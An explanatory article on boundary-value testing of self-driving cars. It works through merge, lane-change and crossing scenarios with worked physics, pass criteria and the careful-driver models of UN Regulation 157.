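# Testing self-driving cars at the extremes: what boundary tests show about ordinary driving, and where the inference fails

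## What is a boundary test of a self-driving car?

A boundary test puts a self-driving car in a short traffic situation whose values are at a limit or just to either side of it. The limit might be the smallest gap in traffic that lets the car merge safely, or the shortest distance at which it can follow another car and still stop in time. Engineers run most of these tests in simulation and some on closed tracks. The idea comes from software testing, where programmers check a program at the edges of its input range because mistakes tend to occur there.

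The obvious alternative is to let the car drive on public roads and count what goes wrong, but serious trouble is rare, so this takes a very long time. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that demonstrating a car's safety at the usual levels of statistical confidence would take more than 11 billion miles. An engineer can instead design short situations that test the difficult moments directly. Regulators also have to settle on a method. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they include a shared method for validating vehicles.

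### The software that drives

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate programs. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and laser scanners to pick out the objects around the car and estimate their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning computes a safe and comfortable path, and control converts the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers call such a system modular. Prediction, planning and control together make up its driving policy, the part that turns what the car perceives into steering, braking and acceleration.

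An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained network that takes in sensor data and outputs driving commands. Training adjusts the whole network at once to improve the final driving, whereas a modular team tunes perception and planning separately, each for its own task. Engineers can't look up the rule for merging in such a network, because it isn't written as a line of code. Tesla switched to this design in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network.

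In practice the two labels overlap. Many current end-to-end systems keep some internal structure, such as a map of the scene from above or a list of objects. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) still count these systems as end-to-end, because training ties every part to the final driving behaviour. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, puts its own system under neither label. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes jointly trained components, explicit representations of objects and roads, and a separate onboard check of every path the network generates.

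For a tester, modular and end-to-end systems differ mostly in which parts can be tested separately. An engineer can test a modular planner alone by giving it a list of positions and speeds. With an end-to-end network, the engineer usually has to supply the sensor data too and judge the resulting driving. Engineers can judge the driving of both kinds, so Li and colleagues could test eight systems in the same situations: the modular Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL, and the end-to-end InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive.

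### A merge, with its parts named

Suppose a car on a side road has to join a main road at a yield sign while another car approaches on the main road. Engineers are testing the driving policy of the joining car, so it is the car under test (called the ego vehicle in papers). The situation is called a scenario. Its road layout is fixed, but it has four adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are each car's speed and distance from the merge point. A test case is the scenario with a specific value for each parameter.

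Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, with the car under test 50 metres from the merge point and the approaching car 55 metres from it. The engineer also needs a pass criterion, the rule for deciding whether a run passes or fails (testers call it an oracle). A simple one is that the two cars must never be within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If neither car changes speed, the car under test is within 5 metres of the merge point from 4.5 to 5.5 seconds after the start, and the other car from 5 to 6 seconds. These times overlap, so the car under test has to brake or speed up to pass the test.

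Now start the approaching car 80 metres away. It reaches the stretch at 7.5 seconds, two seconds after the car under test has left, and the run counts as a pass even if the software never registered the main road at all. Li and colleagues give the general condition. Write x and v for the distance and speed of the car under test, y and w for those of the approaching car, and d for the 5 metres. Two cars that hold their speed can collide only if

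|x/v − y/w| ≤ d/v + d/w

At equal speeds, this means the two distances differ by at most 2d, or 10 metres. Any test case outside that range is uninformative because a car that did not react would still pass it.

A criterion based only on collisions would also pass a car that stops at the yield sign and never moves again. Li and colleagues therefore also check whether the car reached its destination and obeyed the traffic rules. In their analysis, the car under test has two reasonable options at a merge. It can wait, which they call the cautious policy, or go first, which they call the progress policy, and a good driver knows when each is right.

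The operational design domain restricts the parameter values a test may use. It is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. The draft UN rules required manufacturers to describe it in some detail. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the system will meet. If the domain covers only roads with a limit of 50 km/h and drivers who respect it, a merge in front of a car doing 150 km/h is outside the domain. Such a test may also be unfair, meaning that no safe manoeuvre could pass it. A failure would then show nothing about the driving policy.

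### Edges in ordinary software

A unit test checks one component of a program in isolation. Suppose a function takes a speed in whole kilometres per hour and reports whether it is within a limit of 50, but the programmer has typed "less than 50" instead of "at most 50". A unit test calls the function with a chosen speed and compares the answer with the correct one, so it catches this mistake only if that speed is exactly 50.

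One way to choose is equivalence partitioning, in which the tester splits the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike. Here, the classes are speeds from 0 to 50 and speeds from 51 up. According to the *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic textbook of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), one test per class is enough, because if one value in a class exposes a defect, any other value in that class should too. A tester who follows this advice might pick 30 and 70, get two correct answers and miss the mistake.

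In boundary-value analysis, testers use the values at the edges of the classes, 50 and 51. At 50, the faulty function reports that the car is speeding, so the test fails and exposes the fault. ISTQB recommends testing the edges because developers are more likely to make mistakes there, typically by setting a boundary slightly too high or too low, or by leaving it out.

| What the programmer typed | 30 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 70 |
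|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 50 (correct) | within | within | within | too fast | too fast |
| less than 50 | within | within | **too fast** | too fast | too fast |
| equal to 50 | **too fast** | **too fast** | within | too fast | too fast |

*Wrong answers in bold.*

The function in the last row accepts only a speed of exactly 50, so it gives the right answer at both edge values and the wrong one at every lower speed. In *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, Hamburg and Roman (2025) examined ten possible wrong comparisons in a similar check, on the minimum length of a login name. Testing the two edge values caught eight of them. Catching the other two requires also testing the next value on each side, which in the speed example means 49 and 52. Testers call this stricter version three-value analysis, and whether it is worth the extra runs depends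 on how much harm a missed defect could do.

Boundary-value analysis also requires that the inputs have an order and that, if two values belong to the same class, every value between them does too. Speeds classed as within or above a speed limit clearly meet both conditions.

### From numbers to traffic

Researchers have applied both techniques directly to driving. *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen* (2019), a German paper on choosing scenarios for safety testing, groups driving situations by use case, such as changing lanes, and treats each group as an equivalence class. It then searches each group for the test case in which the system scores worst and uses that case as the boundary value. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) also compares scenarios to equivalence classes, because scenarios divide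 up the operational design domain much as classes divide up a program's inputs.

Schick (2023), in *Exploring the Boundaries*, gives an example of one car following another. The car in front brakes as hard as the road allows, and the follower does the same after a short reaction time. When the follower is 20 km/h faster and reacts in 0.7 seconds, the limit is a gap of 42.56 metres. One test case sets the gap at 42.55 metres, which is just too short, and another at 42.57 metres, which is just long enough. Schick also tests the speed difference and the reaction time just either side of their limits, changing one value at a time, which makes six test cases in all.

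The boundary in a traffic situation is harder to test than the one in a speed check. After 50 km/h the next whole number is 51, but there is no next distance after 42.56 metres, so the tester has to choose a precision. Schick chose one centimetre. A merge also has several parameters that act together, so its boundary is a line or a surface rather than a single number. Hamburg and Roman warn that the basic technique does not readily apply to several inputs at once and needs an extension. No rulebook gives the boundary of a merge, as a traffic sign gives a speed limit, because it depends on how hard the car can brake and accelerate. Engineers have to calculate or measure it.

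### Three meanings of "extreme"

People who say that they test a car "at the extremes" can mean quite different things, and the merge separates them.

The boundary may mean the end of a parameter's range. For example, the approaching car could start 1 metre or 300 metres from the merge point. Neither distance requires much judgement from a car standing at the yield sign, since it plainly has to wait at 1 metre and can plainly go at 300.

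"Boundary" may refer to the pass-fail boundary, where one particular car's results change from pass to fail. If a car merges safely ahead of traffic 45 metres away but causes a collision when the traffic is 44 metres away, its boundary lies between those distances, well inside the range. Different software in an identical vehicle could put the boundary at 60 metres. The pass-fail boundary also differs from the feasible limit, which is the hardest value at which some safe manoeuvre still exists. That limit depends on the vehicle's brakes and engine, so it would be the same for both programs.

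Or they may mean something rare or strange, such as Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane may be clear, but it is sensible to take another route. The distances and speeds in that scene need not be near any limit.

Researchers do not consistently use separate terms for unusual situations and situations at a limit. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, distinguishes an edge case, which has one parameter at an extreme value, such as very poor visibility, from a corner case, which combines conditions that are ordinary one by one, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and a car that brakes suddenly. The survey covers both together because other authors use the terms interchangeably. Schick uses "corner case" for unusual situations, while Li and colleagues use it for situations at the limit. Boundary tests examine limits, so a burning vehicle can appear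 in one only after an engineer has found a parameter of the scene that has a limit to test.

### From the hard case to the easier ones

Testers usually run a hard case to learn how the car will behave in easier situations, which are far more common. They infer that a car that passes the hard case will also pass the easier ones.

One test case can be defined as harder than another if every manoeuvre that is safe in the first is also safe in the second. For example, any way of merging that avoids an approaching car 40 metres away also avoids one 60 metres away at the same speed, so the 40-metre case is harder. Similarly, the test gets harder as a queue of stopped traffic beyond the merge point gets closer to it, because the car has less room to brake after joining.

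Consistency is the property that a system which passes a test case also passes every easier one. Li and colleagues, who call it rationality, write that most methods of testing self-driving cars assume it. The German paper on *Szenario-Optimierung* is unusually explicit about this assumption. If the system stays safe in the worst cases of a group, the paper's method assumes that it also does so in the rest and declares it safe. The definition of "harder" guarantees only that a safe manoeuvre is available in the easier case. Consistency also requires the car to carry one out, which depends on how its software selects manoeuvres.

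A consistent car would need far fewer tests. Suppose only two parameters of the merge vary, in steps of one metre: the distance of the approaching car, from 1 to 200 metres, and the distance of the stopped traffic, from 1 to 100 metres. That gives 20,000 test cases for a single starting position and speed of the car under test. If the car is consistent, one pass with the approaching car at 40 metres and the stopped traffic at 20 settles the 13,041 cases in which both distances are at least that long. Li and colleagues conclude that for such a car a small number of test cases around the limit would cover the whole space. A manufacturer could then repeat those tests with a real vehicle on a closed track, which would be impractical for all 20,000.

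## How is a set of boundary tests designed?

To test a merge at its limit, an engineer first has to find the limit. The group that tested the eight driving systems has published a method for doing so. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) develops it for the four modular systems, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) extends it to the four end-to-end systems. The engineer picks a road layout and its parameters, calculates which manoeuvres are safe, places tests on both sides of the limit and writes a pass criterion.

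### The road and the parameters

The method uses four layouts: a merge at a yield sign, a lane change, a crossing with a yield sign and a crossing with traffic lights. Li and colleagues treat a long drive as a series of such situations. They argue that in each one, a driver only has to avoid the nearest vehicle ahead and the nearest vehicle arriving on a road that meets the driver's own. A test with three vehicles can then represent a busy street. This assumption is reasonable for a good driver, but real software may also react to vehicles that should make no difference.

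In the merge, the lane change and the yield-sign crossing, the approaching car has priority, which makes the tests much easier to build. A driver with priority can keep going, so the engineer can script the approaching car's movements in advance. If that car had to give way, its movements would depend on what the car under test did. Li and colleagues think that programming such a car well would be as hard as designing a safe driving system. Priority also makes blame easier to assign, because the car under test had the duty to avoid a collision.

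Each of the three vehicles has a distance and a speed, so six numbers describe a merge. The method fixes two of them at their most demanding values by having the approaching car drive at the speed limit throughout and the traffic beyond the merge point stand still. The remaining four parameters are the distance x and speed v of the car under test, the distance y of the approaching car, and the distance z from the merge point to the stopped traffic.

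*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) names the stages of test design using terms from PEGASUS, a German research project. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, a logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario is a single test case.

### Wait or go

Waiting means stopping before the merge point until the approaching car has passed. Going means speeding up, getting there first and then braking behind the stopped traffic. To work out which of these is safe, the engineer needs three functions:

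- B(v), the distance the car needs to brake from speed v to a standstill
- T(v, x), the time it needs to cover a distance x while accelerating from speed v
- V(v, x), the speed it has reached at the end of that distance

Waiting is safe if B(v) ≤ x. Going is safe if two conditions hold, where w is the speed of the approaching car:

w · T(v, x) ≤ y

B(V(v, x)) ≤ z

The left side of the first condition is the distance the approaching car covers while the car under test gets to the merge point. The second condition requires that the car under test can still stop behind the traffic ahead. Harder acceleration makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder, because the car arrives sooner but at a higher speed.

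If a car accelerates at a constant rate a and brakes at a constant rate b, school physics supplies all three functions:

B(v) = v² / 2b

V(v, x) = √(v² + 2ax)

T(v, x) = (V(v, x) − v) / a

Real driving software rarely accelerates or brakes at a constant rate. Apollo limits its acceleration to 2 m/s², but it builds up to that rate gradually. According to Li and colleagues' calculations, Apollo takes 2.9 seconds to cover 20 metres from a starting speed of 5 m/s, whereas a car accelerating at a constant 2 m/s² takes 2.62 seconds. Apollo's braking also builds up gradually, so it needs 17.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s, compared with 10 metres for a car braking at a constant 5 m/s².

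The engineer can calculate the functions for Apollo from the acceleration rates in its software. End-to-end systems have no such defined rates, so Li and colleagues measured their functions by trial. To find B(v), they started the car at speed v towards an obstacle and moved the obstacle further away on each run until the car stopped in time. To find the other two functions, they let the car drive on a clear road and recorded its time and speed after each distance.

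### The merge in numbers

Suppose the car under test is 20 metres from the merge point and moving at 5 m/s. It accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s². The other car approaches at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h.

Waiting is easy, since the car needs only 2.5 metres to stop and has 20.

If the car under test goes, it reaches the merge point in 2.62 seconds, the solution of 5t + t² = 20. The approaching car covers 39.4 metres in that time, so going is safe only if the approaching car starts at least that far away. The car under test arrives at 10.2 m/s and needs another 10.5 metres to stop, so the stopped traffic must be at least that far beyond the merge point.

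If the car under test holds its speed instead, it arrives after 4 seconds, during which the approaching car covers 60 metres. If the approaching car starts more than 60 metres away, the car under test can go first without changing speed, and passing the test no longer shows that it noticed anything. Only distances from 39.4 to 60 metres test the decision to go. Li and colleagues considered distances up to 320 metres in their experiments. A tester who picked distances at random from that range would choose one between 39.4 and 60 metres about one time in sixteen.

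The car has more freedom at the far end of the window than at the near end. The table gives the gentlest steady acceleration that still gets the car to the merge point first.

| Approaching car starts at | Gentlest acceleration | Speed at the merge point | Room needed beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.4 m | 2.0 m/s² | 10.2 m/s | 10.5 m |
| 45 m | 1.1 m/s² | 8.3 m/s | 6.9 m |
| 50 m | 0.6 m/s² | 7.0 m/s | 4.9 m |
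| 55 m | 0.25 m/s² | 5.9 m/s | 3.5 m |
| 60 m | none | 5.0 m/s | 2.5 m |

The last column matters for the design because it shows that the feasible limit is a curve, with the pair of 39.4 and 10.5 metres at one end. The two conditions for going assume full acceleration, so they require 10.5 metres of clear road however far away the approaching car is. But when that car starts 50 metres away, the car under test can accelerate gently and needs only 4.9 metres. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such gentler manoeuvres make more cases feasible than their formulas predict.

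### What the calculation leaves out

These figures treat the cars as points and allow a gap of zero between them. When the approaching car starts at 39.4 metres, both cars reach the merge point at the same instant, with the approaching car travelling nearly 5 m/s faster. At a crossing their paths would separate again, but in a merge the approaching car is left with no gap to a slower car that is about to brake.

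The 2024 version of the method deals with this by requiring that, when the car under test reaches the merge point, the approaching car still has enough room to stop before that point. If the approaching car also brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 22.5 metres to stop, and the limit rises from 39.4 to 61.9 metres. The later *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* drops this requirement.

An engineer could instead require a gap, for example that the two cars are never both within 5 metres of the merge point. The car under test then has to cover 25 metres, instead of 20, before the other car gets within 5 metres of it.

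| Safety rule | Going is safe from | Going needs no change of speed from |
|---|---|---|
| The car under test reaches the merge point first | 39.4 m | 60 m |
| The cars are never both within 5 m of the merge point | 51.4 m | 80 m |
| The approaching car can still stop before the merge point | 61.9 m | 82.5 m |

So the choice of safety rule can move the limit by more than the width of the original window. With the approaching car at 45 metres, the self-driving car can go safely under the first rule but has to wait under the other two. The last rule is the best guide to a real merge, but the first makes the arithmetic shorter, and the reasoning is the same for all three.

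### Lane changes and crossings

In the lane-change test, the car under test comes up behind a stopped car and can either brake or move into the next lane, where another car is approaching from behind. Li and colleagues assume that the car under test holds its speed while changing lanes and travels 13.5 metres in doing so. At 10 m/s, the lane change takes 1.35 seconds. A car approaching at 15 m/s covers 20.25 metres in that time and needs another 22.5 metres to brake, so it has to be at least 42.75 metres from the point where the car under test enters its lane.

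At a crossing, the car under test must get across before the other car arrives. Li and colleagues used a crossing 20 metres wide. The car from the merge example, starting 20 metres before it, must cover 40 metres. That takes 4.3 seconds, so the approaching car must be at least 64.5 metres away. The car under test leaves the crossing at 13.6 m/s and needs 18.5 metres of clear road to stop, compared with 10.5 metres in the merge.

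In tests with traffic lights, the time limit comes from the lights rather than from an approaching car. The light turns yellow as the test begins, stays yellow for 3 seconds, and is then red in every direction for another 2. To go safely, the car has to enter the crossing within 3 seconds and leave it within 5. At a starting speed of 5 m/s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², it covers 24 metres in 3 seconds, so it has to stop if it starts further than that from the crossing.

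### Which of two tests is harder?

Any manoeuvre that is safe in a harder test is also safe in the easier one. In the merge, with plenty of clear road ahead and the approaching car 45 metres away, the car under test can safely go first at any steady acceleration from 1.1 to 2 m/s². When the approaching car is 55 metres away, any rate from 0.25 to 2 m/s² is safe. The 45-metre case is harder because its safe range falls within the 55-metre range.

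Some pairs of tests can't be ranked by difficulty. Suppose the approaching car is at 45 metres in one test and the stopped traffic is 30 metres beyond the merge point, while in another test these distances are 55 and 6 metres. The second test allows steady accelerations from 0.25 to about 0.9 m/s², and a car that speeds up more than that can't stop in time. This range doesn't overlap with the first test's range, so neither test is harder than the other, and passing one gives no reason to expect a pass in the other.

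The definition also explains why the method fixes two of the six numbers. According to Li and colleagues, a test gets harder if the approaching car is closer and faster at every moment, or if the vehicle ahead is closer and slower. The hardest behaviour that the traffic rules allow is therefore an approaching car driving at the speed limit and a stationary vehicle ahead. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that removing a vehicle also makes a test easier.

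A manoeuvre that is safe in the harder case is not always safe in the easier one, although Li and colleagues state that it is. Going first remains safe, as does stopping until the other car has passed, but merging behind the other car at a fixed time may not. Suppose the car under test holds 5 m/s and reaches the merge point after 4 seconds. An approaching car that started 40 metres away passed that point 1.3 seconds earlier, but one that started 60 metres away arrives at the same moment. A car that merges behind traffic therefore has to time its manoeuvre afresh in each test, even when the test looks easier.

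Li and colleagues use a looser definition in their study of end-to-end systems. They count one test as harder than another if, whenever a safe manoeuvre exists in the harder test, one also exists in the easier test. The safe manoeuvre in the easier test may be a different one, which the car has never shown it can perform. Under the stricter definition, a car that passed the harder test could pass the easier one by driving in exactly the same way, so that definition is a better basis for inferring that a car that passes hard tests will also pass easier ones.

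### Unfair and uninformative tests

Suppose the car under test starts 20 metres from the merge point at 18 m/s, with stopped traffic 5 metres beyond it. The car has 25 metres in which to stop and needs 32.4. Braking can't prevent a crash, however good the software is, so the test is unfair. The engineer can avoid this by checking the conditions for waiting and going before running the test. For example, a car 20 metres from the merge point can stop and wait if it is going no faster than 14.1 m/s.

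A pass criterion can also make a reasonable situation unfair. In the merge example, when the approaching car is 30 metres away, the merging car can wait safely but can't go first. If the criterion requires it to merge ahead, no manoeuvre will pass.

Other researchers use a program to search for crashes, then have to sort the results because the search often produces unfair ones. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) samples the last two seconds before each collision. It counts the collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 metres of space to one side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. The stopping distance assumes braking at 6.5 m/s² and includes a 1.5-metre margin, so it is 18.8 metres at 15 m/s. The paper treats this classification as only weak evidence of a fault that developers could correct.

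In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) build the check into the search. Their program looks for cases that are physically survivable but in which the driving system still fails. They point out that a car that can't brake in time may still be able to steer clear. The three functions in Li's method describe only speed and distance, so the method would class the 18 m/s example as impossible even if the next lane were empty.

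The opposite problem is an uninformative test. In the merge, tests are uninformative when the approaching car starts more than 60 metres away and, as the 5-metre gap shows, also when it starts less than 40 metres away. At these shorter distances, the approaching car has already cleared the merge area by the time a car holding 5 m/s gets there, so even a car that never looked at the main road would merge safely behind it.

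| Approaching car starts at | A car that ignores it | What a careful car can do |
|---|---|---|
| under 40 m | passes | pass behind |
| 40 to 51.4 m | fails | slow down or wait |
| 51.4 to 80 m | fails | speed up and go, or wait |
| over 80 m | passes | go |

*The car under test starts 20 m from the merge point at 5 m/s, and the cars must never both be within 5 m of it.*

Tests in the top and bottom rows can still be useful. At 35 metres, a car that speeds up and tries to go first will fail, so the test can detect recklessness, though not inattention. At 100 metres, a car that stops and waits is being too cautious.

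A finished set of tests is worth checking for both unavoidable collisions and trivial scenarios. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) reports that 141 of 3,730 simulation runs were discarded because the collision was unavoidable. Only 6 of the 373 generated scenarios were trivial, meaning that they never led to a dangerous run.

### What counts as a pass

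Li and colleagues' checking program records whether the car waited or went, and whether it did so safely. At a crossing, it also checks that two vehicles are never inside at once and that the car under test does not stop there. If there is a collision, it assigns fault to the vehicle whose front end hit the other. This rule works poorly for merges, because a car that pulls out too late may be hit from behind. The program also records which car struck which, so a tester can review the result.

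A single overall score leaves out this kind of detail. Li and colleagues compared their method with the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark for driving systems. The benchmark multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.6 for each collision with another vehicle. A car that finishes the route with one such collision and no other incident scores 60, whether or not it could have avoided the crash.

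Myers and Saigol combine strict rules with scores. If everyone else drives reasonably, a car that causes a collision fails outright. A car that leaves too small a gap or disrupts traffic gets a severity score instead. The tester judges those scores over many runs, because a good driver may sometimes accept a small gap to avoid something worse. They write the rules as short scripts, much like unit tests, and run them on a log of each run. If an engineer later decides that a 5-metre gap is too small, they can rescore the old logs without repeating the simulations.

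The criterion also has to catch needless waiting. When the approaching car is 40 metres away, going first takes nearly full acceleration and leaves no gap, so a sensible driver would wait. At 100 metres there is no good reason to wait, but any fixed threshold between those distances is a matter of judgement.

Li and colleagues identify needless waits by comparing the car's decisions across tests. If the car goes first when the approaching car is 45 metres away, it treats that distance as safe, so it should also go first at 55 metres. If it waits at 55 metres, the wait is needless, as it was in 12.7% of Apollo's tests at the yield-sign merge. This comparison can't catch a car that always waits, because such a car never goes first in a harder case. Li and colleagues therefore count waiting at every distance at which going is safe as a separate kind of failure.

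### Where to put the tests, and how many

A boundary needs tests on both sides. In the merge, with the stopped traffic 30 metres beyond the merge point, one test could put the approaching car at 39 metres, where going is unsafe, and another at 40, where it is just possible. A car that always waits behaves safely in both, so only tests with the approaching car further away expose its fault. In the lane change, by contrast, a car that changes lanes without looking passes whenever the other car is more than 42.75 metres away, so only tests at shorter distances can catch it.

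How close the tests should be to the limit depends on how precisely the limit is known. Schick's spacing of one centimetre works for a formula with exact inputs, but the functions of a real driving system are less precise. If T(v, x) is off by 0.1 seconds, the limit for a car approaching at 15 m/s moves by 1.5 metres. Li and colleagues use the calculated limit as a guide. They test distances from 0 to 320 metres in steps of 40, then add more tests wherever the car switches from waiting to going. *How many test cases are enough?*, a recent study from Hiroshima University, uses optimisation to choose the points near a boundary that give the best chance of finding a defect with a fixed number of tests.

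The number of tests grows with the number of parameters. Basic boundary-value analysis, as course slides from Saarland University describe it, uses five values of each parameter: the minimum, the value just above it, a normal value, the value just below the maximum, and the maximum. The tester varies one parameter at a time and keeps the others normal. One test sets every parameter to its normal value, and each parameter adds four more, so n parameters need 4n + 1 tests, or 17 for the four parameters of the merge.

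This assumes that a failure rarely needs two parameters to be extreme at once. A tester can avoid that assumption by trying every combination of the four parameters' five values, which takes 5⁴ = 625 tests. Adding one value just outside each end of every range raises that total to 2,401, or to 25 if only one parameter is extreme at a time. Slides from York University warn that testing every combination often finds few bugs for the effort, and usually recommend cases chosen by an experienced tester instead.

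A more basic problem for the merge is that the test values can miss the limit. If the approaching car's distance ranges from 0 to 320 metres and the normal value is 160, the five values are 0, 1, 160, 319 and 320. None of them lies between 39.4 and 60, so for a car that starts 20 metres away at 5 m/s, even the full set of combinations never tests whether it can speed up and go first. According to the York slides, boundary-value analysis assumes independent variables. In a merge, the limit for one distance depends on the other three parameters, so it can be anywhere in the range.

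Calculating the limit first lets engineers place the tests close to it. The 2024 experiments used four starting speeds for the merge: 0, 5, 10 and 15 m/s. For each speed, the engineers placed the self-driving car at exactly its braking distance from the merge point, so that it had to decide immediately whether to wait or go. They used nine distances for the approaching car and nine for the stopped traffic, which gives 81 combinations per speed and at most 324 in total, before the extra tests near the switch from waiting to going.

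Li and colleagues also show how to cover the speeds in between. In the merge example, a car starting at 5 m/s needs the approaching car to be at least 39.4 metres away. A car starting at 10 m/s reaches the merge point sooner, so 25.6 metres is enough, but it arrives faster and needs 18 metres of clear road to stop. Taking the stricter value for each distance gives a rule for every starting speed from 5 to 10 m/s: going is safe if the approaching car is at least 39.4 metres away and the stopped traffic is at least 18 metres beyond the merge point. The rule excludes some feasible cases, such as a start at 10 m/s with the approaching car 30 metres away, but narrower speed intervals would recover more of them.

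A tester who relies on this rule still has to assume that the car is consistent. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests that rely less on this assumption. They cover each driving skill, such as following another car or responding to one that cuts in, at several levels of risk, from normal driving to near-collisions. The paper proposes this range because modern systems, especially end-to-end ones, can fail in routine driving as well as in rare emergencies. In the merge, a tester would keep some tests at 60 or 100 metres even after the car has passed at 40.

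## Where should the limit be set, and how is it found?

The merge tests use a physical limit, the point at which the car's engine and brakes only just allow a safe manoeuvre. A tester can also set the limit by what a competent human driver could manage or by what the particular system can do, and these three limits can be far apart.

In a cut-in, another car suddenly moves into the lane just ahead. Suppose a self-driving car is passing a slow queue at 60 km/h when a car doing 24 km/h pulls out in front of it. The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. If the self-driving car braked instantly at 7.6 m/s², it would need a gap of 6.6 metres to avoid a collision. A careful human needs time to notice the other car and start braking, and so would need about 21 metres, according to a calculation in UN rules. The limit of a particular driving system could be above or below 21 metres, and only tests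 can find it.

A crash from a gap of 15 metres would be physically avoidable, but it would show the software doing no worse than a careful human driver. An engineer looking for faults would want to know about it, but a regulator deciding whether to approve the car might excuse it.

### A careful driver as the standard

UN Regulation 157 uses the careful-driver limit for automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on a motorway and can ask the driver to take over. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. An amended text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) allows these systems to drive at up to 130 km/h.

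The regulation forbids a system from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Engineers can decide what is preventable by simulating a "competent and careful" driver in the same situation. The self-driving car should avoid any crash that the simulated driver avoids. Crashes that the simulated driver doesn't avoid count as unpreventable, although the regulation expects automated systems to avoid some of them too.

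It offers two models of such a driver. In one, the driver reacts to a fixed threshold, ignoring a neighbouring car until it wanders more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the cars would collide within 2 seconds at their current speeds.

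At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model starts to brake and by about another 9.5 metres while it slows to the other car's speed. Together these give the figure of 21 metres.

The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts whether the neighbouring car's sideways movement would bring it into the path of the self-driving car, then brakes in proportion to the danger. It reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 4 m/s² for a mild risk and up to 6 m/s² in an emergency. In the example, it can start to brake gently at a gap of just under 50 metres, whereas the threshold model never brakes before the gap is down to 20 metres.

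The regulation also contains a direct rule for cut-ins. Let v be the closing speed in m/s, and let T be the time in seconds until the cars would touch if neither changed speed, measured when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The system has to avoid the collision if

T > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

The rule assumes that the other car holds its speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. This looks much stricter than 21 metres mainly because the gap is measured later. If the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s, the gap shrinks by nearly 8 metres between the start of the threshold model's reaction and when the rule applies. Measured from the start of that reaction, the rule's limit is therefore roughly 20 metres.

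### How careful are the model drivers?

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared both models with real drivers. The researchers took 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on public roads for two years. In each, another car had cut in and the driver had braked to avoid it. The researchers rebuilt each scene in simulation and replaced the driver's reaction with each model's.

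| | Threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Compared with the human driver | later in 27 of 34 | earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

In 14 of the 38 cases, the cars would have missed each other even if nobody had braked, so those cases can't show whether a model is good at avoiding crashes. The threshold model crashed in three of the other 24, which is a worse result than three in 38.

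The model crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly. Its delay is the same however sudden the cut-in is, so a faster car gets further into the lane before the model starts braking. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide, a car moving sideways at 1 m/s is already about 0.7 metres into the lane when braking starts. At 2 m/s it is about 1.8 metres in, which is its whole width. In 63% of the real cases, the human driver braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane.

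The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite problem. When the gap is nearly 50 metres and the closing speed is 10 m/s, the model predicts a conflict if the other car drifts sideways at about 0.3 m/s. Cars often drift that much without changing lanes. In five cases the model braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues note that an earlier study of ordinary motorway traffic also found that the model braked for cars that never left their lanes.

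The comparison somewhat favors the human drivers, because the researchers selected near-crashes, in which every driver had avoided a collision. But two-thirds of those drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were closer to average drivers than to careful ones. If so, a model of a careful driver should have braked earlier than they did, which makes the threshold model's delay harder to defend.

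If the model driver reacts too slowly, a self-driving car can be approved even though it crashes where an ordinary person would not. If the model brakes at every small drift, it avoids crashes that no human could have avoided, and the regulation's standard for the self-driving car is then higher than intended. Olleja and colleagues recommend that the models account for the urgency of the situation, for example by using the other car's sideways speed, and that they be checked against real crashes and near-crashes.

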